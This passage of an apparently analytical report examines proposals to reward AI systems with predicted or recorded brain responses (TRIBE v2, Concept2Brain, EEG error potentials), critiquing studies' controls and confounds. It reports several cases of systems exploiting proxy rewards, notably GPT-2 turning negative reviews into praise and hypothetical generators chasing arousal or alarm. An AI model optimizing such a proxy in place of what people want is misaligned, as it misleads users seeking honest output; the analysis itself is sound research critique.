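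Benchetrit and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to generate artificial scans as extra training data for decoding models, which identify the picture a person is looking at. The artificial scans helped when real ones were scarce. In one data set, a decoding model trained on about five hours of a person's real scans plus artificial ones reached roughly 90% of the accuracy achieved with ten hours of real scans. But decoding models trained only on artificial scans performed at chance on that data set and slightly above chance on another. Part of the failure occurred because still pictures are unlike the videos TRIBE v2 was trained on, but the predicted patterns were nonetheless a poor substitute for the patterns in a real person's brain.

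Fine-tuning can recover some of the individual differences in brain responses. D'Ascoli and colleagues took half of each test participant's recordings, at most an hour, trained the whole model on them for one pass, and scored it on held-out data. Scores rose in every data set, to between two and four times those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. But a linear model trained on so little data is a weak baseline. Some of the gain may come from adapting to the scanner and processing software, which everyone in a data set shares. Testing a model tuned to one participant on another's recordings would separate this effect from adaptation to the individual. Fine-tuning for a commercial chatbot would require scanning each user's brain, and the resulting model would itself be a privacy risk.

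### Replicating a study of charts

A developer would mostly want predictions for material that hasn't been used in a brain-scanning study. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 on an unusual kind of material, data charts, for which human results already existed. In 2018, Walden and colleagues had scanned 20 people as they answered questions about bubble charts, which show each observation as a separate mark, and surface charts, which show the same data as a three-dimensional landscape. Nasirzadeh Orang and While turned each of the original charts into a three-second silent video and checked whether TRIBE v2 predicted a stronger response to the same chart type that had produced one in people.

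Experiment 1 used 60 pairs of coloured charts, and the model predicted the right direction in 7 of 9 cortical clusters. In Experiment 2, which used 60 pairs in grayscale, it was right in 4 of 5. Random guessing would get at least 11 of 14 clusters right across both experiments about 3% of the time, and at least 7 of 9 right in Experiment 1 about 9% of the time. Both percentages are somewhat too low, because they treat the clusters as independent even though some of the same visual regions appear in both experiments.

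The agreement was mostly in visual regions. In the frontal lobe, the predicted differences were 0.01 to 0.02 in size, compared with up to 0.14 in visual areas, so even the frontal matches mean little. One reason may be that the volunteers had to answer a question about each chart, while the model received only the picture because Nasirzadeh Orang and While found no straightforward way to give it the question. The missing task is a weaker explanation for the mismatch in the left superior parietal lobule, a region involved in spatial processing. The model predicted a stronger response there to surface charts in both experiments, but Walden and colleagues had found the opposite with coloured charts.

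The replication tested only direction. The model gives one fixed prediction per chart, with no variation between people, so its outputs have no equivalent of the human study's statistical scores. The researchers also had to leave out every cluster in the cerebellum and below the cortex.

### Whether it could supply a value signal

One of the two main valuation regions, the ventral striatum, lies below the cortex. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained a version of TRIBE v2 on eight subcortical regions, including the nucleus accumbens. Its scores there were two to three times lower than in the cortex, though still above chance in most areas. The eight regions also include the lateral ventricles, which contain fluid and no nerve cells, yet the researchers' maps show text and sound contributing to the predictions in parts of them. The signal there may come from neighbouring tissue, or from breathing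 and blood flow that change with the film. Some of the accuracy in the small regions nearby could have the same sources.

The released weights do not predict any subcortical region. Meta states on the model card that the predictions lie on the cortical surface, and provides only a script for training a subcortical version. Subcortical predictions need a separate set of weights, according to the documentation of *tribev2 0.0.4*, an independent port of the software. Fernandez, an outside developer, has produced such a set, and in *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)* reports a correlation of 0.165 on test clips from BOLD Moments, a data set in which ten people watched three-second videos. That figure combines all the regions, and the nucleus accumbens is among the smallest of them, with about 60 voxels on each side of the brain against 550 for the thalamus, according to the port's approximate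 table. A developer who wants a reward based on the ventral striatum would therefore have to train and validate that part of the model, and Meta's licence rules out commercial use of the weights.

The other main valuation region, the vmPFC, is part of the cortex, so the released model gives predictions there, but air in the sinuses can weaken recordings from that part of the brain. None of the classic experiments that d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated tested for value, for example by comparing something people wanted with something they did not. The researchers also extracted the five main patterns from the model's final layer, which resembled the auditory, language, motion, visual and default mode networks. The default mode network is a set of regions that are active when attention turns inward. A pattern related to reward might still exist among the weaker ones they did not extract.

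The way the researchers prepared the recordings creates a less obvious problem. They rescaled the signal at each point in the brain to have a mean of zero over each scanning session, and removed slow drifts. This is standard practice and avoids some false results. But if a session consists of one episode of *Friends*, the average signal is zero whether the viewer loved the episode or was bored throughout. The model can learn which moments of an episode raise activity in the vmPFC, but has little opportunity to learn that one whole episode was better than another. This makes it less suited to rewarding a chatbot, because the reward has to compare whole answers.

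D'Ascoli and colleagues think a more fundamental limitation is that the model treats the brain as a "passive observer". Value depends heavily on what a person is trying to do. Directions to the nearest hospital are much more valuable to someone who is injured than to someone writing a poem, but TRIBE v2 gives the same prediction for both. A developer could include the user's question in the input, but the model learned from people following films and stories who hadn't asked for what they heard.

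The volunteers were healthy adults. D'Ascoli and colleagues say the model does not yet capture development, illness or the diversity of the world's population. If the people whose values matter include children, patients or people from cultures unlike those of the 25 training participants, the "average" response may not match theirs.

Finally, the training data contain no ratings, choices or other labels of preference, so the model is trained to distinguish a liked scene from a disliked one only to the extent that the two produce different fMRI signals. Someone would have to establish separately which predicted signals go with preference. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports a negative result for the simplest candidate, the overall strength of the predicted response.

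### Concept2Brain, a model that predicts EEG

Concept2Brain predicts the brain's electrical response to a picture or a short text, and unlike TRIBE v2, it has been compared with people's ratings. Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) described the model in *Concept2Brain*, published in July. The training data came from 88 people who looked at 360 photographs, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*, reports that the participants were university volunteers who received course credit.

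The model has two main parts. One network compresses each EEG recording into 256 numbers, along with a label for the person, and can turn them back into an EEG trace. A second network starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and text in the same set of 512 numbers, and is trained to translate CLIP's numbers into the 256 EEG numbers. The model outputs a smooth trace, like an ERP averaged over many trials, for any of 88 virtual participants.

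For most pictures held out of training, the predicted and recorded traces correlated at more than 0.6. This can't be compared with TRIBE v2's much lower scores, because ERPs have a similar shape for almost any picture. A model that predicted the same trace every time could also score well. Each virtual participant resembled its real counterpart more than anyone else, but the researchers compared traces averaged over many pictures. The match shows that the model learned the typical shape of each person's EEG, not that it learned which pictures that person reacts to more strongly than other people do.

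Santos-Mayo and colleagues compared predicted responses with ratings for 1,078 new pictures. They looked at the late positive potential, a part of the ERP between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a picture appears. Its predicted size correlated at 0.23 with how emotionally arousing people in earlier studies had rated the pictures, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in those ratings.

Arousal is also different from liking. The late positive potential grows for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. In one demonstration, the model predicted smaller late responses to a short text about a desk than to short texts about an alligator and a beach. An image generator rewarded for a large late positive potential could earn the reward with frightening pictures as easily as with pleasant ones.

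The researchers advise particular caution with text because the model was trained only on data from people looking at pictures. They still tested it on two statements about climate change, one stressing its harmful consequences and the other ways to limit it. The model predicted stronger responses to the statement about harmful consequences. A writing assistant trained on that signal could learn to emphasize the harms and leave out ways to limit them.

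## A driving agent rewarded with predicted brain responses

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving agent whose reward includes a predicted brain response. The researchers recorded EEG from people driving behind a car that kept braking without warning, and trained a network to predict the size of the brain response from the view of the road. An agent then learned to drive a simulated car with those predictions as a penalty in its reward. It scored higher than five other agents trained without brain data, but the experiment doesn't show whether the brain data were the reason.

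### The recordings and the predictor

The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed the data from 20, excluding the others for motion sickness in the virtual-reality headset or for not engaging enough with the driving. Participants wore 64 electrodes and used a steering wheel and pedals in the CARLA driving simulator. In the emergency braking scenario, they followed a lead car travelling at up to 8 metres per second, with another car close behind them. The lead car braked at random intervals of 4 to 7 seconds. Each person drove two sessions of about six minutes, and in two more sessions only steered while software worked the pedals.

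The researchers measured the P3, a positive peak in the EEG 300–500 milliseconds after a rare or unexpected event. It was larger when participants had to brake themselves, which the researchers attribute to greater mental effort. Some of the difference may come from preparing to press the pedal, since they measured the P3 at the top of the head, near areas that control movement. People whose P3 peaked later also tended to brake later, but this correlation was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

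Zhuang and colleagues smoothed each trial and labelled it "high" if the voltage varied by more than 1.7 microvolts from peak to peak, and "low" otherwise. They chose this threshold because it split the trials in half, so "high" means little more than "in the upper half". Single trials are so noisy that some of the labels must be wrong.

A small network with three convolutional layers then learned to predict the label from a short sequence of segmentation images, in which each pixel carries only a category, such as road or car. The network was right on 82% of the test trials, against 50% for guessing. Three larger standard networks reached 79–81% and ran at about a third of the speed. The small network had learned something about the brain response, because when the researchers averaged the EEG from test trials, those it had predicted to be high showed a clear P3 and the others showed a much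 weaker one.

In an ablation in Zhuang and colleagues' supplement, the network was still right 80% of the time when given a single image instead of a sequence. One segmentation image shows neither speed nor brake lights, so most of the accuracy probably came from the layout of the scene, such as how close the lead car was. The researchers also divided the trials into training and test sets at random, not by person. If one driver followed closely and had large brain responses, the network could learn to associate that driver's usual gap with the "high" label, and it might be less accurate for a new driver.

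### The reward and its minus sign

At each step, the agent received

*r* = β·*r*_cog + *r*_collide + ω·*r*_idle + δ·*r*_gap

where ω and δ are weights and the four terms are:

- *r*_cog, the cognitive term, is the predicted probability of a high brain response, from 0 to 1. Its weight β is −1.
- *r*_collide is −100 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
- *r*_idle is −1 when the car moves at less than 0.2 metres per second.
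- *r*_gap depends on the time gap *T*, the distance to the lead car divided by the agent's own speed. It equals *T* if the gap is between 1 and 2 seconds, −1/*T* if it is shorter and −*T* if it is longer, but never falls below −10.

Suppose the agent drives at 8 metres per second. If it is 12 metres behind the lead car, *T* is 1.5 and the gap term is 1.5. If it is 4 metres behind, *T* is 0.5 and the gap term is −2. Suppose also that the network predicts a high response with a probability of 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. With δ at 1, the totals are 1.3 and −2.9. The cognitive term widens the difference between safe and unsafe following from 3.5 to 4.2, but the gap term alone was already higher at the safe distance.

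Zhuang and colleagues chose the minus sign, so the value judgment in this reward came from them and not from the drivers' brains. A P3 indicates that something unexpected or demanding has happened, and a pleasant surprise can produce one too. The researchers interpreted a large response as a sign of mental load or difficulty, and decided that the agent should avoid situations that cause it. With β at +1, the same recordings would have rewarded the agent for seeking out near misses. Donoso's objective gives the brain signal a positive weight because activity in valuation regions is supposed to show that a person likes something, which can't be assumed of the P3.

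### How well the agent drove

The researchers tested the agent on emergency braking and on a left turn through traffic that does not give way. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which falls by 40% with each collision.

| Agent | Source of its training | Braking score | Left-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
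| TD3-lag | The same algorithm with a safety constraint on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| PHIL | Human guidance during training | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| BC | Imitation of human driving, then reinforcement learning | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to people's choices between clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' agent | Predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

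Zhuang and colleagues trained each agent five times from different random starting points. They do not define the figures after the ± signs, which cannot all be standard deviations. The agent completed 85 ± 43% of the braking route on average, and percentages with a mean of 85 can't have a standard deviation above 36. If we nevertheless treat the figures as standard deviations across the five runs, the agent's lead over the vanilla agent in braking is almost four standard errors, which would be strong evidence of an improvement. Its lead over the RLHF agent is only about 0.6 standard errors in each scenario, which could easily be chance.

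The agents were also tested in simulated towns they had not trained in. They learned emergency braking in CARLA's town 7 and were tested in town 4, and learned the left turn in town 1 and were tested in town 5. Segmentation images make this transfer easier because they remove the colours and textures that distinguish one town from another. The type of hazard also stayed the same between training and test. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor works only for the scenario it was trained on.

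They present EEG as a way to avoid the slow work of collecting human judgments, but it saves little time, at least at this scale. For the RLHF agent, three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about 10 hours. The braking recordings would have taken about eight hours for the 20 people analysed, not counting the time to fit the electrodes or the 12 people excluded.

### Would a hazard detector do as well?

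An alternative explanation is that any reasonable warning of danger would have helped the agent. To test this, the researchers could have trained the same small network on the same images to detect a braking car, or to predict whether a collision was less than two seconds away, and given its output the same weight of −1. If an agent trained with this signal had driven equally well, the hazards could have been labeled more easily without EEG.

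Zhuang and colleagues did not run this control, although the simulator could have supplied the labels automatically. They used such labels elsewhere to train the agent's own network to estimate the time to collision as a second output. The control is especially important because every braking trial used to train the brain predictor contained a braking car. The predictor learned to separate braking events with large responses from those with small ones, but the agent received the predictor's output at every moment, including during ordinary driving.

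An earlier experiment did include a simple version of the control. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, measured the pulse in the fingers of four people as they drove through a virtual maze. The pulse wave shrinks when a person is startled or anxious, because blood moves away from the skin. A network learned to predict the size of this wave from the camera image, and an agent received a higher reward when the predicted wave was larger. McDuff and Kapoor then replaced the prediction with a reward that increased with distance from the wall. The agent trained on predicted pulse did better, perhaps because the network also captured dangers such as turning sharply in a tight space. But distance doesn't account for speed, so a network trained to predict collisions would have been a harder test.

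A brain-derived hazard signal may still be useful even if it isn't a value. An engineer can write rules for distance and speed, but would struggle to list everything that alarms an experienced driver, such as a child looking at a ball in the road. Drivers respond to such things without having to describe them. *Brain-in-the-Loop Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Decision-Making* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used near-infrared recordings from 20 participants as a live measure of perceived risk. The resulting agent drove more cautiously in continuously dangerous situations than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. But the researchers combined the brain signal with a physical model of risk, so this comparison alone does not show how much the brain signal contributed.

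The reply is reasonable for driving, where almost everyone wants to avoid danger, so the predicted response can always count as a penalty. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because a surprising answer may contain an insight, a joke, an insult or a mistake, and someone would still have to judge whether the surprise was welcome.

In *Embodied Cognition Augmented End2End Autonomous Driving*, Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used an EEG model to shape a driving network's visual features rather than its reward, so they didn't have to choose a sign. They found that the network planned better than the standard versions.

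### Earlier work with live error signals

Zhuang and colleagues built on experiments with error-related potentials, which are ERPs that occur when a person notices her own mistake or a machine's. In *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) found that no single waveform defines these potentials. The peaks and delays differ even between similar tasks, and some components resemble the P3. For teaching a machine, an error signal still has an advantage over a general response to surprise, because a person can recognize an action as wrong only by comparing it with what she wanted. Treating the signal as a penalty therefore has some basis in her judgment.

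In *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez (2010) recorded people watching a robot at work and used their brain responses as the robot's reward. A larger study, *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), had 12 people teach a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm to reach a target. The participants knew where the target was, but this information was not given to the device. It started with random movements, and after each one a decoding model used the EEG to estimate whether the person considered the movement a mistake. The model was right only about 74% of the time, yet the devices reached about 12 targets in 100 movements, compared with about 2 for random movement.

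Iturrate and colleagues also checked whether the decoding model was detecting eye movements as people followed the device. The same method did no better than chance at telling one direction of movement from another. The robot arms also learned to reach targets on the left and right after the researchers had trained the decoding model only on targets above and below. The model's accuracy stayed about the same as the devices improved and mistakes became less frequent, so it was not simply detecting rare events.

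Others extended the method to new tasks. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) taught a robot which action to take in response to each human gesture. They detected errors with 91% balanced accuracy in seven people. Xu and colleagues used error potentials to speed up the training of game agents. One of their games, described in the data set *EEG Error Related Potential signal using an atari-based maze game*, was a ten-by-ten maze whose only built-in reward was for winning or losing.

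In some later experiments, nobody watched the agent. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. By the end of training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with error signals in its reward, 54% with a detailed reward designed by hand, and none with a reward based only on success and collisions. The error signals came from older EEG recordings of 12 people watching a different robot, so software had to choose which recording to pair with each of the arm's movements. The result shows that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but it doesn't show that the agent learned what those people wanted.

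The signal's weight matters here too. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a simulated arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the error signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5. At 0.5 it also had the fewest collisions, which suggests it was too cautious to finish the task. McDuff and Kapoor's car likewise barely moved when the predicted pulse dominated its reward.

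### What changes when the signal is predicted

As in Donoso's proposal, predicting the brain response means a person doesn't have to respond to everything the system does. Zhuang and colleagues' network could score a million scenes in under an hour and a half. A predictor can also penalize a dangerous scene before anything goes wrong, whereas an error potential comes only after a mistake.

But like TRIBE v2, a predictor that receives only the scene has no information about what a person is trying to do. If one person wants the robot arm to go left and another wants it to go right, training the arm on their live error signals will produce different movements, while a predictor would give any movement the same reward for both people.

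## Reading preferences about AI outputs from EEG

Three recent experiments extend the idea behind error-related potentials from a machine's movements to text and images. Each recorded people's EEG as they read or judged, and used it to infer their preferences. In all three, the EEG contained some information about the judgment. But a developer already has the text or image, and usually a reward model, so the EEG is useful only if it improves on predictions made from those. Only one experiment tested EEG against existing reward models, and it found no improvement.

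### Three experiments

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) used existing EEG recordings of twelve people reading 400 sentences from film reviews and judging whether each was positive, neutral or negative. They paired each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones and labelled the positive one as preferred. They fitted a decoding model, built on the language model Llama 3, that takes the words of a sentence and the EEG recorded as people read each word. For new sentences, the model scored the positive one higher in 82.9% of pairs.

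The researchers used the decoding model's choices to train GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write more positive film reviews. They trained it with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other text, without a separate reward model. When scored by GPT-4o, the reviews were about as positive as those from a model trained on people's explicit ratings.

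Zhang and colleagues, whose image experiment Donoso cites, recorded EEG from ten healthy young adults. Each person saw 130 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The researchers asked for each rating twice and dropped the trials in which the two answers differed. LaBraM, a network pretrained on large collections of EEG, identified the rating correctly 80.7% of the time. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reached 77.9%. Zhang and colleagues used the predictions to decide when an image generator should try again.

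*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a data set presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has EEG recordings from 21 people who compared pairs of answers from AI models that take both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred, but combining them with pretrained reward models did not beat the reward models alone.

| | Harada and Oseki | Zhang and colleagues | *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* |
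|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 10 | 21 |
| Material | Film-review sentences | AI-generated images | Pairs of AI answers |
| Task | Identify the tone | Rate as satisfied or unsatisfied | Compare the answers |
| Input to the model | Text and EEG | EEG | EEG, alone or with reward models |
| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 82.9% | 80.7% | Better than noise; the abstract gives no figure |
| Training and test data | Different sentences, same readers | Several folds; division of trials not described | Not given in the abstract |
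| Result without EEG | 79.3% | Not tested | No worse than with EEG |
| Use in the AI system | Training data for GPT-2-large | Deciding when to revise an image | Trial addition to reward models |

### What EEG adds to information already available

Suppose a decoding model can pick the more positive of two film reviews from EEG alone. If the EEG reflects the reader's response to words such as "dazzling", a program that counts such words could pick the same review without EEG. The EEG is useful to the extent that it adds information about the preference beyond what the prompt and output provide. This added information is the conditional mutual information I(*P*; *B* | *X*), where *P* is the preference, *B* the brain recording and *X* the prompt and output. It can be zero even when *B* alone predicts *P* well.

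Harada and Oseki did make this kind of comparison. Their decoding model scored 79.3% with text alone and 82.9% with text and EEG, so adding the EEG removed about a sixth of the errors. When they replaced the EEG with random numbers, the score fell to 75.4%. The ranking was the same with a second version of Llama 3, where the scores were 79.1% with text alone, 81.6% with text and EEG, and 77.4% with text and random numbers.

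However, the text-only model was a weak baseline because it was trained on only about 360 labelled sentences at a time. A stronger baseline would have been the classifier the researchers later used to grade GPT-2's reviews, which others had already trained on film reviews. The random numbers are also a weak control, since they mainly make training more difficult. A better control would pair each sentence with real EEG from a different sentence, which would keep every property of the signal except its connection to the text.

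The effect on GPT-2 is even weaker evidence. Labels from the text-only decoding model produced a policy about as good as the one trained with EEG, so the EEG may have contributed little. Harada and Oseki had human ratings for only 47 sentences, which they made into 506 pairs, and they restricted all the methods to those pairs. A comparison this small could easily miss a real difference between EEG labels and explicit ones. The EEG also did not remove the need for labels, because the decoding model needed labels for nine-tenths of the sentences to infer preferences for the remaining tenth.

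*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to a developer's real decision because it compares EEG with existing reward models on preferences about AI outputs. Real EEG did better than noise but did not improve on the reward models. Both results can hold because EEG can contain information about a preference that the reward model already captures.

The EEG may still add useful information even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right about 80% of pairs and an EEG decoding model about 70%, their errors are independent, and neither outputs a confidence level. When they disagree, the reward model is still right 63% of the time, so the best rule is always to follow it, which leaves accuracy at 80%. But when they agree, the reward model is right 90% of the time, so the EEG could help identify doubtful pairs for people to recheck. The researchers also describe their method of combining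 the two signals as exploratory, and a better method or more data might improve accuracy.

The EEG matched people's own preferences better than it matched labels produced by an AI. This is encouraging, because the recordings might contain personal information that is unavailable to an AI annotator. But the same people supplied both the EEG and the judgments, so traces of the physical act of answering could also produce this pattern.

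Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the image alone would have predicted the rating, although they calculated several automatic scores of how well each image matched its prompt. Their revision loop also lacks a control. In the loop, a multimodal AI model criticizes the image and rewrites the prompt whenever the EEG score is below 0.5, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the five people who judged the results were satisfied with 65% of first images and 92% of final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, the figures were 3% and 28%.

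The EEG signal indicates only whether to make another image, not what is wrong with the current one. Suppose the rewriting did not help, and each new image was no more likely to satisfy the viewer than the first. A decoding model that is right 80% of the time would still raise GPT-4o's figure to about 88% and Stable Diffusion's to about 10%, because it would reject most bad images and keep most good ones. The reported figures are higher, so the rewriting probably helped as well. The researchers could have measured the EEG's contribution by running the same loop with the AI critic deciding when to stop.

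### Eye movements, muscles and the button press

EEG can show a person preparing to press a button before they press it. If the same finger always means "satisfied", a classifier can succeed by detecting which finger the person is about to move. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, then declined. Removing the electrodes over the motor areas reduced accuracy less than removing any other group.

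These results make movement an unlikely explanation for most of the accuracy, but they don't exclude it, because the brain can begin preparing a voluntary movement more than a second in advance. The experiment could easily be changed to settle this by varying which button means "satisfied" from trial to trial and telling people which one it is only after they have looked at the image.

The classifier could also rely on differences in reaction time. If people take longer to reject an image than to accept it, the image appears or disappears at a different point in a window measured back from the press. The classifier could then predict the rating from the timing of the brain's response to that change on the screen. Researchers can check for this by trying to predict the rating from the reaction time alone.

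Removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy the most, from 80.7% to 75.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prefrontal cortex's role in judgment. But the frontal electrodes are also closest to the eyes and forehead muscles, so they would pick up eye movements and frowns. Viewers may look around an image more when they suspect a mistake, for example to count the objects when the prompt asked for seven ice cubes and three coins.

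The researchers recorded four channels around the eyes but discarded them before the analysis. They describe filtering, resampling and scaling the data, but not correcting for eye movements. They could test how much the eyes contribute by trying to predict satisfaction from the discarded channels. Eye movements are somewhat less likely to explain the support vector machine's results, because it used only frequencies from 8 to 45 hertz and most of the voltage from eye movements is at lower frequencies. However, muscle activity overlaps with this range.

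In Harada and Oseki's data, software matches segments of the EEG recording to words according to how long the reader looked at each word, so differences in viewing time may leave a trace in the EEG features. Other researchers have improved sentiment analysis with eye tracking alone, so the decoding model should be compared with one that receives the text and the viewing times but no EEG. If that model did equally well, the prediction would still be useful, but an eye tracker would be a cheaper and more comfortable way to get it.

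### The tone of the text

The twelve readers' task was to identify the tone of each sentence, and they never said which sentences they liked. The tone labels came from an existing data set of film reviews. A reader may recognize a scathing review as negative and still enjoy it more than a flattering one. Even a perfect decoding model would therefore have measured whether a sentence sounded positive, not whether the reader liked it.

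The labels were also the same for every reader. Within the ten groups of sentences, there are 3,640 pairs of a positive sentence with a neutral or negative one, which is the number of test pairs Harada and Oseki report. They therefore counted each pair once, not once per reader, so the experiment could not show whether two readers had different preferences.

GPT-2 learned what the labels rewarded, and as training progressed it wrote positive continuations even for clearly negative openings. Given the start of a negative review that asks whether we "really need a 77-minute film", the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. Someone who wanted an honest review would be worse off with this model than with the original.

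To separate tone from preference, researchers could show people a patient's question with two answers, a cheerful one that is wrong and a worrying one that is right. If the decoding model predicts from EEG that people who prefer the second answer prefer the first, it is measuring tone. Pairs on which people disagree would be especially informative, because researchers can't predict who will choose which answer from the text or from a reward model that gives everyone the same score.

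### Recordings from the same block or the same person

EEG voltages drift slowly as the contact between electrodes and skin changes and as people tire. As with fMRI, recordings made close together in time therefore resemble each other, whatever the person is looking at. A long dispute about recognizing images from EEG shows how much this can inflate accuracy.

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 categories. All 50 photographs in a category appeared in one block, for half a second each, with a ten-second blank screen between blocks. A network identified the category from the EEG 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But the training and test sets both included photographs from every block, so the network could identify the category by recognizing the block, without detecting anything about the photograph.

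Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, found strong evidence that this had happened. When they trained classifiers on five of the six people and tested them on the sixth, accuracy fell to about chance. Accuracy was also at chance for a new volunteer who saw the categories in mixed order. They then gave all the photographs in each mixed block the same arbitrary label. Several classifiers identified these labels almost perfectly, as long as the slow drift remained in the recordings.

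Spampinato's team had also used the EEG to build a new image classifier, which they presented as driven by the human brain. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG-derived codes with random ones, constrained only to be more similar within a category than between categories. The resulting classifier was at least as good, so the brain data seems to have added nothing.

The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated their result, but still reached about 50% accuracy after filtering it out. They argued that a network that only recognized moments in time would also match the blank screens to the neighbouring categories, but theirs did so only slightly better than chance. They attributed Li and colleagues' findings to the volunteer becoming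 inattentive during sessions of over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original experiment. However, when Palazzo and colleagues recorded six people with the categories in mixed order, classification accuracy was also at chance.

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attached electrodes to ten watermelons, recorded each for more than an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in earlier studies. With labels from an image experiment, a simple network identified the 40 image categories with 88.8% accuracy. With labels from an emotion experiment it reached 88.7%, but this fell to 24.7%, about chance, when the researchers kept each block entirely in either the training or the test set. The experiment shows that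 drift alone can produce such scores, but not how much of a human result comes from drift, since a human recording also contains responses to the images. *Don't Push the Button!*, a 2024 paper on data leakage, agrees with the critics and traces the problem to the way the original team collected the data.

How much a shared recording inflates the score depends on what the training and test sets have in common. *CoupleFlow* (2026) examines models that infer from EEG which of two voices a person is listening to. Accuracy rose by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points when both sets contained parts of the same trial, but by at most 2 points when they shared only the stories. A subtler problem can occur when the software that cleans the data also uses the test recordings. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (2024) checks for this and finds no effect on accuracy. The guide *Best Practices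 in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting recordings by session, block or person rather than shuffling individual trials.

Shared blocks probably don't explain much of Zhang and colleagues' result, because satisfying and unsatisfying images appeared in random order within each block. Recognizing the block would reveal only how often the person was satisfied during it. If that rate varied between 40% and 60%, a classifier using only this information could reach 60% accuracy at most. The selection of trials is a greater concern, because the researchers dropped inconsistent ratings, which removed many of the images people were unsure about. If a quarter of the images in ordinary use were ambiguous and the classifier performed at chance on them, its overall accuracy would fall from 81% to about 73%.

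A person who uses her own EEG headset can first train it on her own responses, so the right measure for that use is accuracy on people whose data was used in training. But Donoso's proposal needs a signal that works for readers who have never worn electrodes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is still limited without calibration to the person, and the results of Santaniello and colleagues also suggest this.

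### People who cannot speak or move

For most users, clicking a button is easier and more accurate than wearing electrodes, but not for people with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement but often leaves clear preferences intact. An AI system that drafts messages or draws pictures could help them a great deal if it could detect whether they were satisfied. Because they cannot click, EEG could be useful to them without being more accurate than clicking. *L-Mind*, a data set for hands-free image editing with signals from the brain and body, has a similar purpose.

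The evidence for this use is still indirect. Zhang and colleagues' participants were healthy and about 21 years old, and they supplied the training labels by pressing buttons. People who can't press a button would have to provide labels in another way, perhaps with eye movements, or by looking at images that obviously match or contradict a description. If they can control their eyes reliably, an eye tracker that lets them choose directly may work better than EEG. The method would be most valuable to people with no reliable movement, but the decoding model's accuracy would also be hardest to check for them.

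Consent would have to come from a deliberate answer. A classifier trained to recognize satisfaction with images does not measure whether a person agrees to be recorded, and her brain will respond to an image either way. If her illness is progressive, she could give consent while she can still communicate, and say what should happen if she later seems to object. She should be able to let the system choose between drafts without letting the company store her recordings or train other systems on them. She also needs a way to stop the system that does not depend on the satisfaction classifier. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent and for safeguards against decoding private mental states without permission.

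Correction is just as important, because errors would be frequent. If she would approve of 65% of a system's drafts and the classifier is right 80% of the time, about 12% of the drafts it accepts would be ones she wanted to reject. That error rate is tolerable for a picture, which she can replace, but dangerous for a message to her doctor about stopping a treatment.

The system should therefore show her what it has inferred and give her time to object before it sends anything. Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.5 for everyone, but a system could require a much higher score for important messages and treat scores in the middle range as "don't know". It could also ask more than once. If the errors were independent, a majority of five readings at 80% accuracy would be right 94% of the time. In practice, if the classifier misreads her response to a draft once, it is likely to misread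 it again, so the system should vary the question, for instance by asking whether the draft is wrong. Her carers could also check the system regularly with questions whose answers they already know, and switch it off if its accuracy declined.

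## Fine-tuning language models on brain scans of moral judgment

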